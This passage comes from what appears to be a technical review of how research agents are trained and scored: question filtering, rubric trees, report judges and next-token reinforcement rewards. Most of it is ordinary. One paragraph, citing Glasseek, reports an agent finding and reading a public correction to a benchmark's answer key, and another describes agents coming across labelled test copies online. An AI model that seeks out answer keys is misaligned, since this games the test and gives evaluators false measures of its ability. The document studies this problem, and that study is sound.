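The pass-rate filter rarely removes questions with two right answers, because they look moderately difficult. Suppose two papers fit a question but only one is marked correct. If the model always finds one of the two and picks each equally often, it earns the reward on half of its attempts, and the question passes an eight-attempt filter more than 99% of the time. A good question that the model answers correctly one time in ten passes only 57% of the time.

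Databricks therefore adds a quality filter. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the question, the reference answer and the final response from each attempt. It removes the question if the failures seem to come from ambiguity or from a wrong reference answer. The filter can detect a second right answer only if one of the attempts found it. It may also remove good questions, because GPT-4o-mini doesn't receive the source documents and a plausible wrong answer could make a clear question look ambiguous. After both filters, the first round of training used 1,218 search questions.

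Tao and colleagues use a different safeguard, in which a separate model call answers the question from its source documents without seeing the proposed answer. They discard the question if the two answers differ. This removes questions with invented answers and questions that the documents don't settle, but it also removes sound questions that are too hard for the solving model even when it has the right documents.

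The rule cannot detect a second right answer elsewhere in the collection. In the archive example, the solving model would receive the chosen paper and a few related documents, and would correctly name that paper. One of the other 20,000 papers could still have 48 participants and a Portuguese-trained author. Agreement therefore shows that the answer follows from the selected documents, but the agent has to search the whole archive.

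### What training on these questions achieved

Tao and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much models can learn from the questions alone, because they trained models directly on the questions without first showing them examples of good searches. The models could make up to 60 tool calls, such as searching or opening a page, and were rewarded mainly for correct final answers.

They also tested an additional reward for each tool call, which is the TRACE method itself. A frozen copy of the starting model estimates how likely the reference answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. Let $d$ measure how far the average log probability of the answer's tokens is below zero, plus a small constant. The basic credit for a tool call is

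$$\log \frac{d_{\text{before}}}{d_{\text{after}}}$$

A call that reduces $d$ from 5.12 to 1.57 earns 1.18. A call that reduces it by the same amount, from 10.66 to 7.11, earns only 0.41 because the answer remains very unlikely. The total credit depends only on the first and last values of $d$, so unnecessary searches don't increase it. The full method weakens this guarantee slightly because it also gives each call some of the credit for the next two.

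In one failed attempt, the agent had to find how many of three women shared a surname. The correct answer was two. The agent had already found enough evidence, but it then searched an incomplete page for the name, found nothing and concluded that none of them had it. That search received a credit of −4.05. A reward based only on the final answer would have penalised the earlier, useful searches too.

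The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, while the other tests use the live web. GAIA contains general assistant tasks, and xbench-DeepSearch contains research questions in Chinese.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 4.4 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
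| Reward for the final answer (GRPO) | 36.4 | 10.8 | 45.6 | 37.0 |
| Final answer and tool calls (TRACE) | 42.6 | 12.9 | 52.0 | 45.0 |

Rewarding the final answer added 28 points on BrowseComp-Plus, and credit for tool calls added another 6.2. The gains carried over unevenly to other tests. On the original BrowseComp, which asks the same kind of question but requires the live web, the score rose by only 8.5 points in total. Each configuration had a single training run, so the smaller differences may be partly chance.

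Tongyi DeepResearch, a model of similar size, scored 43.4 on BrowseComp, compared with 49.7 for OpenAI's o3. But Tongyi DeepResearch was trained much more extensively, including on text about searching, worked examples from stronger models, and the live web, so we can't tell from its score how much the generated questions contributed.

Databricks tested whether training on several types of task helps. It trained one version of its model only on search questions, another only on writing biomedical reports, and a third, called KARL, on both. The reward for a report depended on how many required points it covered. The table compares the three versions on BrowseComp-Plus and on four tasks that none of them had trained on.

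| Training tasks | BrowseComp-Plus | Software help | Financial reports | Lists of entities | Company notes | Average of the four new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 52.9 | 72.7 | 45.9 | 33.4 | 51.2 |
| Search questions | 59.6 | 51.6 | 77.0 | 44.1 | 32.4 | 51.3 |
| Reports | 42.2 | 56.7 | 68.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 53.3 |
| Both | 58.5 | 55.2 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 35.7 | 53.7 |

Training on search questions alone raised the BrowseComp-Plus score by 14.9 points but barely changed the average on the new tasks. It raised the report-writing score only from 66.0 to 68.0. Training on both kinds of task improved scores on all four new tasks, whereas each model trained on a single task got worse on at least one of them.

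*KARL* claims that models trained on varied tasks generalise substantially better, but these results support a weaker conclusion. The combined model beat the report-only model by 0.4 points on average across the new tasks, though the report-only model had three rounds of training and the combined model had two. The test on company notes has only 57 questions, so small differences there mean little. There is stronger evidence that adding reports to search training helps than that adding search to report training does.

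A further experiment suggests that much of what the model learned from search questions was how to summarise its own history, which the agent does repeatedly during a long search to save space. Databricks tested the untrained model and the search-trained model in the searching and summarising roles. When the untrained model did both, it scored 0.44. Using the trained model only for searching raised the score to 0.46, while using it only for summarising raised it to 0.54. When the trained model did both, the score was 0.57.

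### Remembered and leaked answers

An inverted question tests search only if the agent can't answer it from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5, an open model, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly without search tools in at least one of four attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy was lower. Other models scored lower than MiniMax M2.5, but each answered a substantial share from memory.

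In another experiment, six models searched a collection that no longer contained the documents supporting the answers. They solved 6.2% of the questions on average, again counting the best of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tools. Irrelevant documents drew them away from answers they could have given from memory. In a related analysis, more than half of the search queries followed up ideas that the models had produced themselves rather than found in a document.

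LiveBrowseComp uses human-written questions about obscure facts from the previous 90 days to reduce the role of memory. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort on both tests. This suggests that some of the models' success on BrowseComp came from remembering answers and then confirming them. The new questions will also become less useful for this purpose as later models train on newer text.

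Agents can also find the answer key online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak. Search results may reveal a test's name or a question's number, a page may give some of the question's context that narrows the search, or a page may contain both the question and its answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* found that, for about 3% of the questions, agents came across labelled copies of three other tests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

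*Glasseek* (2026) describes a case from BrowseComp in which an agent, while searching, found a public report that one of the stored answers misspelled a name. The agent recognised that the report might concern its own question, opened it and read the correction. The judge still marked its final answer wrong, and the reason is unclear from the record. An agent can therefore look for the answer key without scoring higher, so accuracy alone won't reveal the behaviour. In training, a successful search for the key would earn the full reward, making the agent more likely to search for it again.

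### Searching a fixed collection

One remedy is to replace the live web with a fixed set of documents. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus mainly to make comparisons fair and repeatable, because commercial search engines change over time and researchers can't inspect how they work. A fixed set can also keep models from finding answer keys, as long as none of its documents contains one.

The researchers began with all 1,266 BrowseComp questions and used o3 to find supporting pages. It gave no usable evidence for 124 questions, and they couldn't download at least one necessary page for another 137. The students checked the remaining 1,005. To make the search harder, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that a search engine returned for them. The final dataset has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

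Because the collection is fixed, researchers can measure the effect of the search tool separately from the agent's skill. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a search tool that compares meanings. A score on the live web doesn't separate the agent's skill from the quality of its search engine.

A collection of 100,195 documents is much smaller than the web, however, so it contains fewer plausible wrong answers. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* that this makes the right page much easier to pick out. Their BrowseComp-Wikipedia benchmark has 232 questions and an index of 25,587,229 documents, and their own search method found only 36.14% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results.

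Other researchers have expanded BrowseComp-Plus. *RIVO* (2026) adds 30,206 documents and keeps only questions for which people have confirmed a chain of evidence leading to the answer. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a version with 553,240,576 web documents. For each of its questions, an automatic check, an independent agent and human reviewers all had to find evidence in the collection for every step of the reasoning.

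Larger collections make the search more realistic, but they also raise the chance that a question has several right answers. In the archive example, multiplying the number of papers by 100 would raise the expected number of other papers that fit the question from 0.5 to 50. Checking each step that leads to the stored answer would not reveal these other papers.

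## Agents trained on short answers when the task is a report

An agent that answers an inverted question can stop once it has found the right name or number, but a report requires more. Suppose a city council asks whether it should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The agent has to:

- choose what matters, such as cost, winter range and the capacity of the local grid
- reconcile sources that disagree, for example a manufacturer that promises 400 kilometres per charge and a bus company that gets 250
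- cite a source for each claim, so that the council can check it
- state doubt, for example that few electric buses are old enough to show how long their batteries last

Answering a question such as "How many electric buses did Oslo run in 2024?" requires searching but almost none of these skills. This may be why training on search questions barely improved report writing in Databricks's experiments with KARL.

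### Scoring a report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, built a widely used test of report writing. It has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, written by specialists, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model judges each report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, using detailed criteria and weights that it generates for each task. It reads the report alongside a reference report and scores both. The final score is

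$$\frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

so 0.5 (usually written as 50) means that the two are equally good. Du and colleagues added the reference because the judge gave nearly all reports high scores when it read them alone.

They also compared the judge's preferences with those of experts on 50 of the tasks. The judge agreed with the experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, and the experts agreed with one another on 68.4%. So the judge agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, but the experts disagree with each other on almost a third of pairs.

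The four main criteria don't include stating doubt or citing sources. A cleaning step removes the citation formatting before scoring, and a language model separately checks whether each cited page supports the statement attached to it. Well-supported citations don't guarantee a good report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had 94.0% of its citations supported but scored only 28.5 for report quality, while Gemini's research agent had 81.4% supported and scored 48.9. Gemini may have had an advantage, because the reference reports came from the same agent and the judge was also a Gemini model.

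### Two agents with the same base model

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the research agent QUEST-30B from the same open model as Tongyi DeepResearch. Tongyi's generated questions each have a single answer. QUEST's roughly 8,000 training tasks include about 5,900 objective tasks with several checkable requirements each, and 2,200 open-ended tasks that ask for a report.

| Test | What it asks for | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
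|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | A hard-to-find fact | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answers to expert-level questions | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | Short answers to general assistant tasks | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | A fact from a fixed collection | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| WideSearch | Many facts at once | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Answers that meet several constraints, with links | 16.7 | 28.6 |
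| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Tongyi leads on three tests with short answers. QUEST leads on BrowseComp-Plus and on tests that require many facts, links or a report. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, notes that Mind2Web 2 does not cover report writing, so only the last two tests measure it.

Xie and colleagues conclude that an agent's training data shapes its skills. The comparison fits this view but does not isolate the effect of the data, for several reasons:

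- **QUEST learned from Tongyi.** Tongyi DeepResearch produced the worked examples that QUEST imitated. When it failed an objective task, Xie and colleagues showed it the detailed results and let it try again. GPT-5.2 then polished the reports.
- **QUEST had other training and tools.** It first trained on about 1.36 million examples of summarising and extracting information. It also relies on GPT-5-mini to compress its search history.
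- **The scores have different origins.** Xie and colleagues ran Tongyi on three of the tests and took its other five scores from earlier publications.
- **No experiment changes only the type of question.** None of the runs replaces QUEST's tasks with single-answer questions and keeps everything else the same.

QUEST's training reward for reports also uses the four main criteria, reference report and scoring formula of DeepResearch Bench, so part of QUEST's lead on that test may come from learning what the test rewards. QUEST has a larger lead on LiveResearchBench, which did not supply the criteria. But QUEST-35B, which uses a newer base model and beat QUEST-30B on all seven other tests, scored only 68.2 on LiveResearchBench, so a single result on that test deserves caution.

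Human raters also ranked QUEST above Tongyi. Four people ranked anonymous reports from four agents on the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, with 1 as the best rank. QUEST averaged 2.29 and Tongyi 3.79, compared with 1.83 for OpenAI's agent and 2.09 for Google's. This suggests that the difference between QUEST and Tongyi isn't just a verifier error by the automatic judge. The difference could still reflect a specification error, because the people used the same four criteria as the judge.

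In experiments with QUEST-35B, imitating the worked examples raised most objective scores but lowered the report scores below those of the untrained model. Reinforcement learning then raised the report scores substantially but slightly lowered the scores on HLE and GAIA.

### How a rubric tree works

A *rubric tree* divides a task into requirements and those requirements into simple checks called leaves. Mind2Web 2 introduced the method with human-written tasks, and QUEST generates the trees automatically. For an objective task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searches the web, collects requirements, arranges them in a tree and then writes a question that fits the tree. GPT-5 turns the tree into a Python script that scores answers.

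The check exists before the question, as with an inverted question, but the tree can test an answer's properties instead of comparing the answer with a stored name. The instructions forbid Claude from requiring one particular answer when several could fit. In the earlier archive example, a tree could accept any paper with 48 participants and a Portuguese-trained first author, which would remove the specification error.

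Each leaf of an objective task scores 1 or 0, and each parent normally averages the scores below it. But if a *critical* check fails, its parent scores 0, and if a *sequential* step fails, the later steps fail too.

Suppose the task is to name four hotels in Lisbon that have a pool and accept dogs, with a link for each. Each hotel is a branch, and its pool, dog policy and link are critical leaves. If three hotels meet every requirement and the fourth does not accept dogs, the branches score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the answer scores 0.75. Exact matching would give no credit for the three good hotels.

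Some trees still work like a single-answer question. One QUEST task is to name the two listeria outbreaks that caused deaths in the United States in 2024, give the company and number of deaths for each, and say which was deadlier. Every check is critical, so one wrong figure reduces the score to zero.

For open-ended tasks, a language model judges every leaf on a scale from 0 to 10. For objective tasks, the Python script runs the checks and combines the results, and it also uses a language model as a judge. Xie and colleagues don't list which leaves need the model. Code alone can confirm that an answer contains a link, but not that the linked page supports a claim, because that requires reading the page.

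### Combining task quality and citations

The reward for each output is

$$R = 0.75\,s_{\text{rubric}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{fact}}\,s_{\text{rubric}}$$

where $s_{\text{rubric}}$ is the score from the rubric tree and $s_{\text{fact}}$ is the share of citations that support their claims. GPT-5-mini judges the citations, and the calculation leaves out any that it can't settle. An answer without citations gets $s_{\text{fact}} = 0$.

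In the hotel example, suppose that the answer cites pages for ten claims: the pool and dog policy of each hotel, and two remarks about breakfast. The pages support eight of the ten claims, so $s_{\text{fact}} = 0.8$ and

$$R = 0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 \approx 0.71$$

For a report, the judge compares the output with a reference report written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the DeepResearch Bench formula. A program then converts the result into one of five levels. A result of at least 0.5 gives 1, at least 0.475 gives 0.75, at least 0.45 gives 0.5, at least 0.425 gives 0.25, and anything lower gives 0. For example, if the judge gives the output 0.72 and the reference 0.78, the result is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.78) = 0.48, so $s_{\text{rubric}}$ is 0.75. A report that scores less than about 74% of the reference's score gets no reward.

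| Output | $s_{\text{rubric}}$ | $s_{\text{fact}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel answer above | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| A report as good as the reference, without citations | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A report slightly worse than the reference, with every citation supported | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A very poor report with every citation supported | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the citation score by $s_{\text{rubric}}$ prevents the policy from earning a reward for accurate citations in a useless report. But $s_{\text{fact}}$ measures only the share of citations that are supported, not how many claims are cited. A report that cites one easy claim can get an $s_{\text{fact}}$ of 1, and so can a report that accurately cites one study but ignores three that contradict it. Reconciling sources earns a reward only if the rubric scores it.

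### Scoring schemes that failed

Xie and colleagues tried two simpler ways of scoring reports before choosing this one. In the first, the judge read each report alone and marked every criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied. About half the total scores were close to the maximum, so they hardly distinguished good reports from poor ones.

They then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model and record a win, a tie or a loss. Early in training, the policy lost nearly every time, so nearly every score was 0 and GRPO had almost no differences to learn from. The final scheme can distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one.

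### How reliable the checks are

People agreed with the Python scripts on 108 of 110 judgments about objective tasks, and both errors were false acceptances. Judging reports is less certain. Xie and colleagues had two models rank the same three reports for each of 45 tasks. The rankings were identical on 28 tasks, and the models disagreed on 22 of the 135 pairs of reports, or about 16%. Most disagreements involved reports with similar scores, but small differences between outputs also affect a GRPO update.

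The quality of the generated tasks is harder to establish. In an early sample of 50 scripts, two did not run properly and six had errors, such as adding requirements that the question never mentioned. A later audit found that 97 of 100 scripts matched their tasks, but it covered only tasks that Tongyi had solved, which excludes many broken ones. The 864 objective tasks used for reinforcement learning were the ones Tongyi never solved, so more of them may be broken.

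### Training directly on reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach to Tongyi. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-5's work on both short questions and reports, then used reinforcement learning only on questions that need long answers, about 9,000 of them.

The rubrics change during training. Before training starts, a model reads web search results and writes criteria for each question. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the policy's reports and the pages found for them, then adds criteria that reward useful new information or penalise bad behaviour, such as copying passages word for word so that the citations match perfectly. The system then drops criteria on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that separate them best.

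| Stage of training | Average of four report tests | Average of three short-answer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with search tools | 31.9 | 47.5 |
| After imitation | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on long answers | 65.6 | 61.3 |

Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 50.0 on the report tests, 15.6 points behind DR Tulu, a much smaller model. But one of those tests scores citations, which Tongyi doesn't provide. Without that test, the gap is 6.8 points.

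Training on long answers also raised scores on short ones by 3.3 points, but the gain did not extend to every kind of search. DR Tulu scored 1.6 on Mind2Web 2 when Xie and colleagues ran it, compared with 16.7 for Tongyi. One possible reason is that DR Tulu's standard setup allows only ten tool calls per question, while QUEST trained with up to 100.

Of these studies, an experiment on the imitation stage comes closest to a controlled test of whether short questions prepare a model for reports. Removing the long-form examples from training substantially lowered scores on all the report tests. Removing the short questions lowered the short-answer scores but hardly changed the report scores. This is good evidence that short questions are a poor substitute for reports when a model learns by imitation, but the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning on short questions.

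Shao and colleagues also continued one training run both with and without its citation reward, and the results were similar, so most of the improvement seems to come from the rubrics. But they found that a higher reward in training didn't always mean better test scores.

### Starting from reports that experts have written

Huawei's *SearchArt* (2026) extends the inverted question to reports. It treats an existing survey or research report as the answer and has a language model infer the question:

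1. For English, a program looks for academic papers since 2020 with words such as "survey" or "review" in their titles, then favours those with peer review or many citations. For Chinese, language models judge the quality of reports from public sources.
2. A language model reads the document and writes a research question that it would answer well. For example, a survey of systems that retrieve documents before answering might become a request to analyse their methods, tests and limitations.
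3. The question leaves out the title, authors and other details that would lead an agent straight to the document. It can also include a cut-off date, so that the agent doesn't have to cover later findings.

This method relies on experts, rather than a generated rubric, to decide what matters. Their reports also show how to reconcile sources and organise evidence. But each report is only one of many good answers to its question. *SearchArt*'s outcome reward compares the policy's final answer with a reference, first by rules and then, if the rules are inconclusive, with a language model. That works well for short answers, but rules can rarely determine whether two surveys are equally good.

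SearchArt's 27-billion-parameter model improved from 44.7 to 52.55 on DeepResearch Bench and from 61.0 to 70.06 on BrowseComp. Its training data combined questions derived from expert reports, hard factual questions, and questions modelled on users' everyday requests. The results don't separate the effects of the three types, so it's unclear how much the questions derived from expert reports contributed to the higher report score on DeepResearch Bench.

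## Predicting the next piece of a text as a reward

*SearchArt* has a language model infer the question that an existing report answers. Ordinary text doesn't need this step, because cutting it at any point produces a question and its answer. If a physics text reads "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared", a program can show the policy the first five words and check whether it predicts "size". A text of 1,000 tokens supplies 999 questions. Nobody has to label anything, and comparing two strings leaves little room for verifier error.

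Language models already learn to predict text in *pre-training*, the first stage of their training, when an algorithm adjusts the model so that the actual next token becomes more probable. In reinforcement learning, the policy also reasons in writing before it predicts, and the reward reinforces the reasoning that led to good predictions. Developers hope that learning to predict the next line of a proof makes the policy better at proofs, and that learning to predict good prose makes it better at writing.

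### Naming the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). It has four steps:

1. A program cuts a text and gives the policy everything before the cut.
2. The policy writes eight outputs. Each one reasons about what might come next and ends with a prediction.
3. A program compares the prediction with the real continuation, byte by byte.
4. GRPO makes the successful outputs more likely.

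The reward for a prediction $y$ that is $l$ bytes long is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = x_{\ge t}[1:l] \text{ and } l \in L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x_{\ge t}[1:l]$ stands for the first $l$ bytes of the real continuation and $L$ is the set of lengths at which one of its tokens ends. In the physics example, "size" earns 1 and so does "size and". The prediction "si" earns 0 because it stops inside a token. "Magnitude" also earns 0, although it would make an equally good sentence. Dong and colleagues tried three other rewards, including one that checks only the first token, and got similar results.

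Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so RPT filters them out. A small model estimates the probabilities $p_i$ of the 16 most likely next tokens, and a program calculates their entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 0.06 if one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, and 1.10 if three tokens are equally likely. The program drops positions whose entropy is below a threshold.

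The training text was a collection of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. The starting model had 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that each model predicted correctly in 200 held-out samples from the same collection. Even the "easy" positions have an entropy above 0.5.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
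|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The rise from 3.3% to 45.1% comes mostly from the policy learning an unfamiliar task. Direct prediction is a fairer baseline, and RPT beat it by 3.5 points on the easy positions.

Dong and colleagues then tested the model on 200 questions with verifiable answers. It answered 56.3% correctly, compared with 51.2% for the starting model. After further training on 256 such questions, the two models scored 58.3% and 52.7%. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain part of the gain.

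RPT also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 68.9% to 71.1%, and on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, from 36.1% to 39.0%. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 91.5% in mathematics but fell from 81.5% to 78.5% in economics. The RPT model beat a model with 32 billion parameters on both tests, but the larger model had to answer without reasoning. Both tests are multiple choice, so these results don't show whether RPT helps with open-ended tasks.

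### Rewarding reasoning that makes the real text more probable

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply the idea behind probability rewards for a reference answer to ordinary text. The policy writes some reasoning $c$, and the reward is

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the real next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\bar{p}$ is the probability that a slightly older copy of the model gives to the same token without reasoning. If the copy gives "size" a probability of 0.25 and the reasoning raises it to 0.50, the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Reasoning that lowers the probability to 0.10 earns −0.92.

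RLP's reward can distinguish helpful reasoning from slightly more helpful reasoning, while RPT gives both 1 or both 0. RLP therefore doesn't need to filter out easy tokens. In the experiments, it picked one token at random from each document.

The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over mathematics and science tests. The last column shows results after all three models had the same further training, which ended with verifiable rewards.

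| Additional pre-training | Average score | Average after further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

Further training cut RLP's lead over the unmodified model from 5.7 points to 3.2. In a larger model, with 12 billion parameters, RLP raised the average from 42.8 to 61.3, but further training cut the lead to 2.8 points.

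Hatamizadeh and colleagues provide the best evidence that the method works on text other than competition problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 34.2 to 41.7 after training on academic papers, 41.6 after mathematics textbooks and 42.1 after web data. The web data seems to have been question-and-answer pairs taken from web pages, which resemble exam questions more than most web text does. The tests also covered only mathematics and science.

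They also compared RLP with RPT. When both trained on the same mathematics text, RLP scored 43.4 and RPT scored 41.7. When both used the same amount of computation on a broader dataset, RLP scored 42.9 and RPT scored 35.7. The comparison may understate what RPT can do, because the starting model had not yet learned to reason, whereas Dong and colleagues had used RPT on one that had.

RLP takes a lot of compute because it works much better with long reasoning. The average score was 11.5 when the reasoning was limited to 64 tokens and 42.2 when the limit was 2,048. With 16 attempts per position, the policy may therefore generate more than 32,000 tokens to learn from a single token of text.

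### Predicting a whole sentence

A single token often carries little meaning. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT), have the policy predict the next sentence, or fill in a missing sentence when it can also see the one that follows. A language-model judge $G$ decides whether the prediction $\hat{s}_i$ means the same as the real segment $s_i$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(\hat{s}_i, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

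Training maximises the average reward for next sentences plus $\lambda$ times the average reward for missing ones, where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

At first, the judge accepted a prediction only if it meant the same as the real sentence. But sentences vary in how much they contain, from a single formula to the whole solution to a subproblem, so the policy often predicted more than one sentence's worth of content and lost the reward. The final version shows the judge the next several sentences of the real text and accepts any prediction that matches the beginning of that passage. This gave longer outputs and better results in mathematics. But relying on a judge brings back the verifier errors that RPT avoids by comparing bytes.

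RLPT raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro, from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME problems. After further training on mathematics with verifiable rewards, the model reached 29.9% on the AIME problems, compared with 27.6% without RLPT.

The training text included Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations, but Li and colleagues also added selected mathematics questions with answers, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the general text. Li and colleagues also didn't train a model on the same text in the ordinary way, so the gain could have come from the text itself rather than from reasoning about it.

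Other questions can come from the same text. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) hides parts of a solution, or shuffles its steps, and asks the policy to restore them. For shuffled steps, the reward is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of steps in the wrong position}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

so a policy that swaps two of five steps earns 0.6.

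### What a right-or-wrong reward discards

Suppose that a story contains the words "She opened the door and saw her", and that in texts like this one the next word is "brother" 40% of the time, "neighbour" 35% and "dog" 25%. A policy names these words with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. Its average right-or-wrong reward is

$$0.40\,q_1 + 0.35\,q_2 + 0.25\,q_3$$

which is highest when the policy always says "brother". Ordinary pre-training instead uses *log loss*, which penalises the model according to how improbable it found the real word. The average log score is

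$$0.40 \log q_1 + 0.35 \log q_2 + 0.25 \log q_3$$

and it is highest when the model reports the true chances, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

| Probabilities of "brother", "neighbour" and "dog" | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.345 | −1.08 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | −1.84 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | −∞ |

Reinforcement learning moves the policy down this table. If the policy starts by choosing each word with its true probability, its average reward is 0.345. Saying "brother" earns 0.40 on average and "neighbour" earns 0.35, so both become more likely, while "dog" earns 0.25 and becomes less likely. As the policy says "brother" more often, its average reward rises past 0.35. "Neighbour" then earns less than the average too, so the policy eventually stops saying it.

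Log loss doesn't have this effect because it pays more for correct predictions that the model considers unlikely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that training with log loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of

$$\frac{1}{\text{the model's probability of the real token}}$$

for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the model reports the true chances, "brother" is right 40% of the time and pays 2.5, and "dog" is right 25% of the time and pays 4. Each word earns 1 on average, so nothing pushes the model away from the true chances.

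The right-or-wrong reward discards two kinds of information. One is the range of acceptable continuations. If a passage has ten choices where the likeliest word has a 0.40 chance, a policy that always picks that word writes a passage that a real text would match only about once in 9,500 times. The other is how predictable the next word was. The policy outputs "brother" whether the chance is 0.40 or 0.99, so a developer can't tell from its answer when the model should abstain.

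RPT's filter makes this problem more common. It keeps positions with high entropy because those should need reasoning. But entropy is high both when the next token is hard to work out, as in a calculation, and when several tokens would fit equally well. In the second case, reasoning can't reveal which one the writer chose. RLP instead rewards the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the actual text, so on average its reward is highest when reasoning leads the model to give each possible continuation its true probability.

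This loss is harmless, or even useful, when there is only one right answer. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to say whether a list of 50 signs has an even or odd number of minus signs. A quarter of the training examples worked through the list step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. After ordinary next-token training, the models worked step by step about a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise, so they were right about 62.5% of the time. Rewarding correct answers made them work step by step nearly always, and their accuracy quickly reached 100%.

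Wu and colleagues found something similar when they changed the pre-training loss. Models that concentrated more probability on the real next token did better in later reinforcement learning on mathematics than models that kept more varied predictions. For stories or advice, however, people may want some of the variety that the reward removes.

Dong and colleagues report only how often RPT's predictions were right, so their results don't show how much of this variety RPT loses in practice. A later study of the method found that the policy's outputs became steadily less varied during training.

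### Ordinary training on the same text

The main objection to these methods so far comes from Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* that earlier experiments compared reinforcement learning with a weak alternative. That alternative was training a reasoning model on ordinary text alone, which can make it stop reasoning at length. This probably explains why, in Dong and colleagues' experiments, ordinary next-token training on the mathematics text cut the starting model's accuracy from 51.2% to 10.7%.

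Tang and colleagues used a model with 30 billion parameters and two mathematics datasets: 421,000 short solutions without detailed reasoning, and 152,000 long chains of reasoning generated by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. They tried several ways of training on the short solutions, then trained every model on the same problems with verifiable rewards. The table shows each model's average score on six sets of competition mathematics problems.

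| How the model learned from the short solutions | Before verifiable rewards | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (long reasoning only) | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary training on them, then on long reasoning | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| RPT, after long reasoning | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| RLPT, after long reasoning | 51.2 | 63.6 |
| Ordinary training on a mixture of both | 24.6 | 67.4 |

RPT and RLPT helped compared with leaving out the short solutions, but ordinary training on the mixture helped more and used less than one-sixtieth of the computing time. Before the final stage, the model trained on the mixture was the worst, because the mixture had temporarily disrupted the format of its answers. Comparing the models at that point would have led to the opposite conclusion.

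The mixture's advantage also doesn't seem to come from covering more text. When Tang and colleagues added RPT or RLPT after the mixed training, the final scores stayed about the same or fell slightly.

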